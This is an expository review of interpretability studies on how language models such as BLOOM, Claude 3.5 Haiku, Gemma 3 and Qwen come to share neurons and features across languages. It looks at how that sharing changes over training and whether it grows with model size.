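Late in training, the 500-neuron lists for two languages in BLOOM 560M shared about 83 neurons on average, or a sixth. Two random lists would share only two or three, because the model has 98,304 feed-forward neurons. Most of the increase in overlap came before step 100,000, and the later checkpoints look almost the same. The lists matched well for related languages such as Hindi and Marathi. They also matched well for Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts, so shared characters can't fully explain the overlap.

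The layers containing the best neurons also changed during training. Before training, the first layer had more of them than any other layer. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to an untrained model having no information except which words a sentence contains. The first layer's lead was even larger at step 1,000. By step 100,000, many of the best neurons were in deeper layers, and overlap between languages was greatest in layers 10 to 17. This helps to rule out the possibility that the overlap comes merely from symbols that stay the same in translation, such as the % sign for *percent*, one of the 200 senses. Overlap from such symbols should be greatest near the input.

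The model may have had hardly any concepts at step 1,000, so low overlap at that point doesn't show that it had separate ones for each language. The text it generated is better evidence for merging.

### What each checkpoint writes

For each word sense, Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 best neurons and fixed them at their median activations on sentences in one language that contain the sense. They then had BLOOM 560M generate 100 texts per sense, prompted with only a marker token, and ran a language detector on the texts. The table shows the results for neurons found using Spanish text.

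| Training step | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Mostly punctuation |
| 10,000 | Mainly Spanish, with a good deal of English, Portuguese and Chinese |
| 100,000 | Mainly English, then Chinese and Spanish |
| 200,000 | More French than before |
| 300,000 | Mainly Chinese, English and French |
| 400,000 | Mainly English, with much less Spanish |

At step 10,000, the Spanish neurons for *earthquake* produced Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, neurons found the same way produced the English sentence "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Neurons found from Chinese text also produced English. Neurons found from Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

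This suggests that the neurons for a sense at first also encoded its language and later mostly did not, but it doesn't show that the model converted a Spanish concept into English. BLOOM was trained on more English than any other language, and probably writes a lot of English by default. The changes between steps 100,000 and 400,000 may reflect shifts in that default, which Riemenschneider and Frank could have measured by generating text without fixing any neurons. They also counted only the languages of the generated text, so the only evidence that it stayed on topic is a handful of examples.

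After training, BLOOM still has neurons that can set its output language. Kojima and colleagues made BLOOM 1.7B write in a chosen language 93% of the time by holding the activations of 2,000 of these neurons at fixed values. Training therefore seems to separate what the model writes about from the language it writes in, without removing the language signal.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) supports this with a different method, crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but find matching features in several checkpoints at once. After about 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had separate English and French features for conjunctions and relative pronouns, and the few features the two languages shared were mostly for punctuation. Later checkpoints had more abstract shared features, including one for the concept of a boss and eventually one for adjectives followed by a preposition.

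Models can develop a space partly shared across languages without training on translated text. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares four models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four developed a partly shared space. The pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, and they reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

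### Key neurons for a language

*Converging to a Lingua Franca*, by Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), follows the same change without choosing particular concepts. They ran 100 Bible verses in nine languages through BLOOM 7.1B and averaged every neuron's activation over each verse. This gave one long list of numbers per verse, which they scaled to length 1. From the cosine similarities S between these lists, they computed two scores:

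language score = average S (same language, different verses) − average S (different languages, different verses)

meaning score = average S (different languages, same verse) − average S (different languages, different verses)

If the three averages were 0.7 for two verses in one language, 0.6 for translations and 0.5 for unrelated verses in different languages, the language score would be 0.2 and the meaning score 0.1.

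During training the language score fell and the meaning score rose. If all the activations had just become more alike, both scores would have fallen, so the opposite movements are good evidence of a real change. The model also got better at reading a story in one language and choosing the right ending in English. However, Bible verses are an odd test because the training text probably contains many of them in several languages, and a model might recognise a famous verse that it couldn't otherwise relate to its translation.

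To find the "key" neurons for a language, Zeng and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds to the similarity between verses in that language. For French, this contribution is

c_French = Σ a_i × a_j

where a_i and a_j are the neuron's values on verses i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of French verses. They then compared it with the neuron's contributions in all nine languages, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

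z_French = (c_French − μ) / σ

A neuron is key for French if z is above 2. With nine languages, a neuron can be key for at most one. A neuron that contributes equally to French and Spanish and nothing to the other seven scores 1.87 for both, so it is key for neither. This may be why languages with close relatives in the test have so few key neurons. Spanish has 7,182 and Portuguese has 8,865, while Arabic has 46,313.

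The threshold is lenient in that a neuron whose nine contributions were random draws from a normal distribution would still be key for some language 15% of the time. In the fully trained BLOOM 7.1B, 42% of neurons are key for one of the nine languages, whereas LAPE selects at most 1%.

The next table shows how much perplexity on news articles rose when Zeng and colleagues switched off one language's key neurons.

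| Neurons switched off | Number | Rise in that language | Rise in the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15,935 | 22% | 3–5% |
| French | 14,040 | 20% | 1–2% |
| Vietnamese | 45,758 | 83% | 14–18% |
| Arabic | 46,313 | 309% | 47–109% |
| Indonesian | 15,201 | 1,498% | 3–6% |
| Random | 49,152 | – | 10–13% in all nine |

Zeng and colleagues' claim that the other languages remain largely unaffected is true for French and Indonesian but not for Arabic, whose key neurons matter more to English than English's own key neurons do. The Indonesian result fits the LAPE results, which also showed far more neurons for Indonesian than for any other language in BLOOM.

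The total number of key neurons fell during training, and those that remained became more concentrated in the first few layers. Riemenschneider and Frank's classifier, however, became worse at identifying the language from the first layer. Both results can hold because the key neurons were found using averages over whole verses, which can reveal a language when the single random token given to the classifier does not.

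### Do larger versions of BLOOM share more?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the measurements on five sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. In both families the larger models had lower language scores and higher meaning scores. They conclude that larger models align languages better.

Later work confirms the effect of training more clearly than the effect of size. Wang and colleagues found no clear trend in the number of shared neurons over the same range of sizes in BLOOMZ. Gidi and colleagues compared the attention heads used for verb agreement in five sizes of BLOOM, three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. The similarity between languages rose with size in some families and levelled off or barely changed in others. Models that were better at the task didn't reliably share more between languages, and instruction tuning changed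 little.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A larger model could represent a verse and its translation more similarly without using more of the same heads for verb endings. Still, larger models do not always share more between languages, even within BLOOM.

The usual explanation for sharing, however, implies that smaller models should share more because they have less capacity. Riemenschneider and Frank argue that a model has too little capacity to store every concept separately for each language, so training forces it to compress them into shared concepts. Their experiments don't settle whether smaller models share more, because the 500 best neurons are 0.5% of those in BLOOM 560M but 0.1% of those in BLOOM 7.1B, and they tested the larger model on half as many senses.

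Alternatively, sharing may be useful at any size, because what a model learns about earthquakes from English text also helps it predict Spanish text. A larger model might just be better at learning what the languages have in common. This would fit both the results over training and those of Zeng and colleagues across model sizes.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The best-known claim about size comes from a comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, which Anthropic researchers published in March 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their site for interpretability research. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each paragraph. They measured the overlap between a paragraph and its translation with the Jaccard index (features active in both, divided by features active in at least one)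 and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

In both models, features near the input and output were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were shared more between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features overall than the other model, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which use different writing systems. Anthropic summarises the overall difference as "more than twice the proportion" of features shared between languages.

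When Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of 27 features from the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages. Interventions show that the model uses at least some of the shared features. When researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the question. But they had to set the new features to six times their normal activation, so the features may be only part of the mechanism.

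The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size because it covers only two models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they were trained on the same text or for the same length of time. The features also come from a separate dictionary for each model. If one dictionary has separate English and French features for "large" while the other has a single feature for both, the measured overlap will differ even if the models work in the same way.

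### Measurements across sizes in 2026

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes within one family, Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer at every size. Karne compared the features active at the last token of each version of 300 sentences.

Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which made it possible to change only the script. The table gives the average overlap across all layers of the 27B model, calculated with Anthropic's formula.

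| Versions compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, then declined towards the output. The smaller models showed the same general pattern, though the curves were noisier at 1B. Karne included them to check whether the pattern held at other sizes, and doesn't report that sharing increased with size. So a model with one billion parameters already has features that respond to meaning across languages and scripts, and making it 27 times larger doesn't change how they are arranged.

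Differences between model families can be much greater than differences between model sizes. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the share of features that are active on the same problem in different languages. In Gemma 3 4B, the share was 87–96% at every layer tested. The 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3 followed nearly the same curve, rising from 11–15% to 50–62% in deeper layers. In a Llama model, the share was only 4–6%.

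The 4–6% figure for Llama may reflect the dictionary more than the model, because Brinkmann and colleagues found many grammatical features in Llama 3 8B that several languages shared. Comparing a small Llama with a larger Gemma would show a very large difference that looked like an effect of size but had another cause.

### Size, data and training length

Training can change how much languages share neurons, even when model size stays the same. The shift towards shared neurons that Chen and colleagues found in newer models also appears between generations of similar size, such as Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Size can't explain the shift between these models, but more data, better data or a different training method could, since Alibaba changed the training text and much else between generations.

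Chen and colleagues also scored each model by how much damage removing a shared neuron does compared with removing an exclusive one. The score was low for Llama 3.2 1B, medium for Llama 3.2 3B and high for Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern may reflect differences in training as well as size, because Meta made the two smaller models by cutting down the 8B model and training them to imitate larger ones.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, models that were each trained on only one language, different for each model, became steadily more similar as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Some of the similarity between languages in large models may likewise come from learning each language well.

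Larger models do better on behavioural tests. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that they are better at using knowledge from one language in another, with smaller gains at the largest sizes. *ATLAS* (2025) considers size and training length separately and finds that size has the larger effect. Training on one language sometimes harms another in small models, but this interference is much weaker in larger ones. That result doesn't show what changes inside the model. A larger model may share more of what is useful between languages, or it may have room to keep conflicting languages apart.

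Comparing GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM can't isolate the effect of model size. Their versions with 1.54, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, respectively, are about the same size, so the differences between them must come from something else. The smallest GPT-2 and BLOOM 7.1B differ sixtyfold in size, but they also differ in languages, amount of training text, vocabulary and architecture. GPT-2 was trained on very little text in any second language, so it can share little between languages.

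Within the BLOOM family, the five versions up to 7.1B come much closer to differing only in scale, because they have the same tokeniser and corpus and trained on the same 341 billion tokens. But the vocabulary's share of the parameters falls from nearly half in the smallest version to about 15% in the 7.1B one, so the layers grow about twentyfold while the whole model grows thirteenfold.

A larger model also usually learns more from the same number of tokens, so it may share more across languages only because it is further along in learning. In a family of models that differed only in size, one could compare checkpoints with the same loss instead of the same number of steps. If sharing were then equal at every size, larger models would merely reach the same level of sharing sooner. If larger models still shared more, size itself would matter. If they shared less, the compression explanation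 would gain support. BLOOM's public checkpoints are sparse, but they are enough for a rough version of this test.
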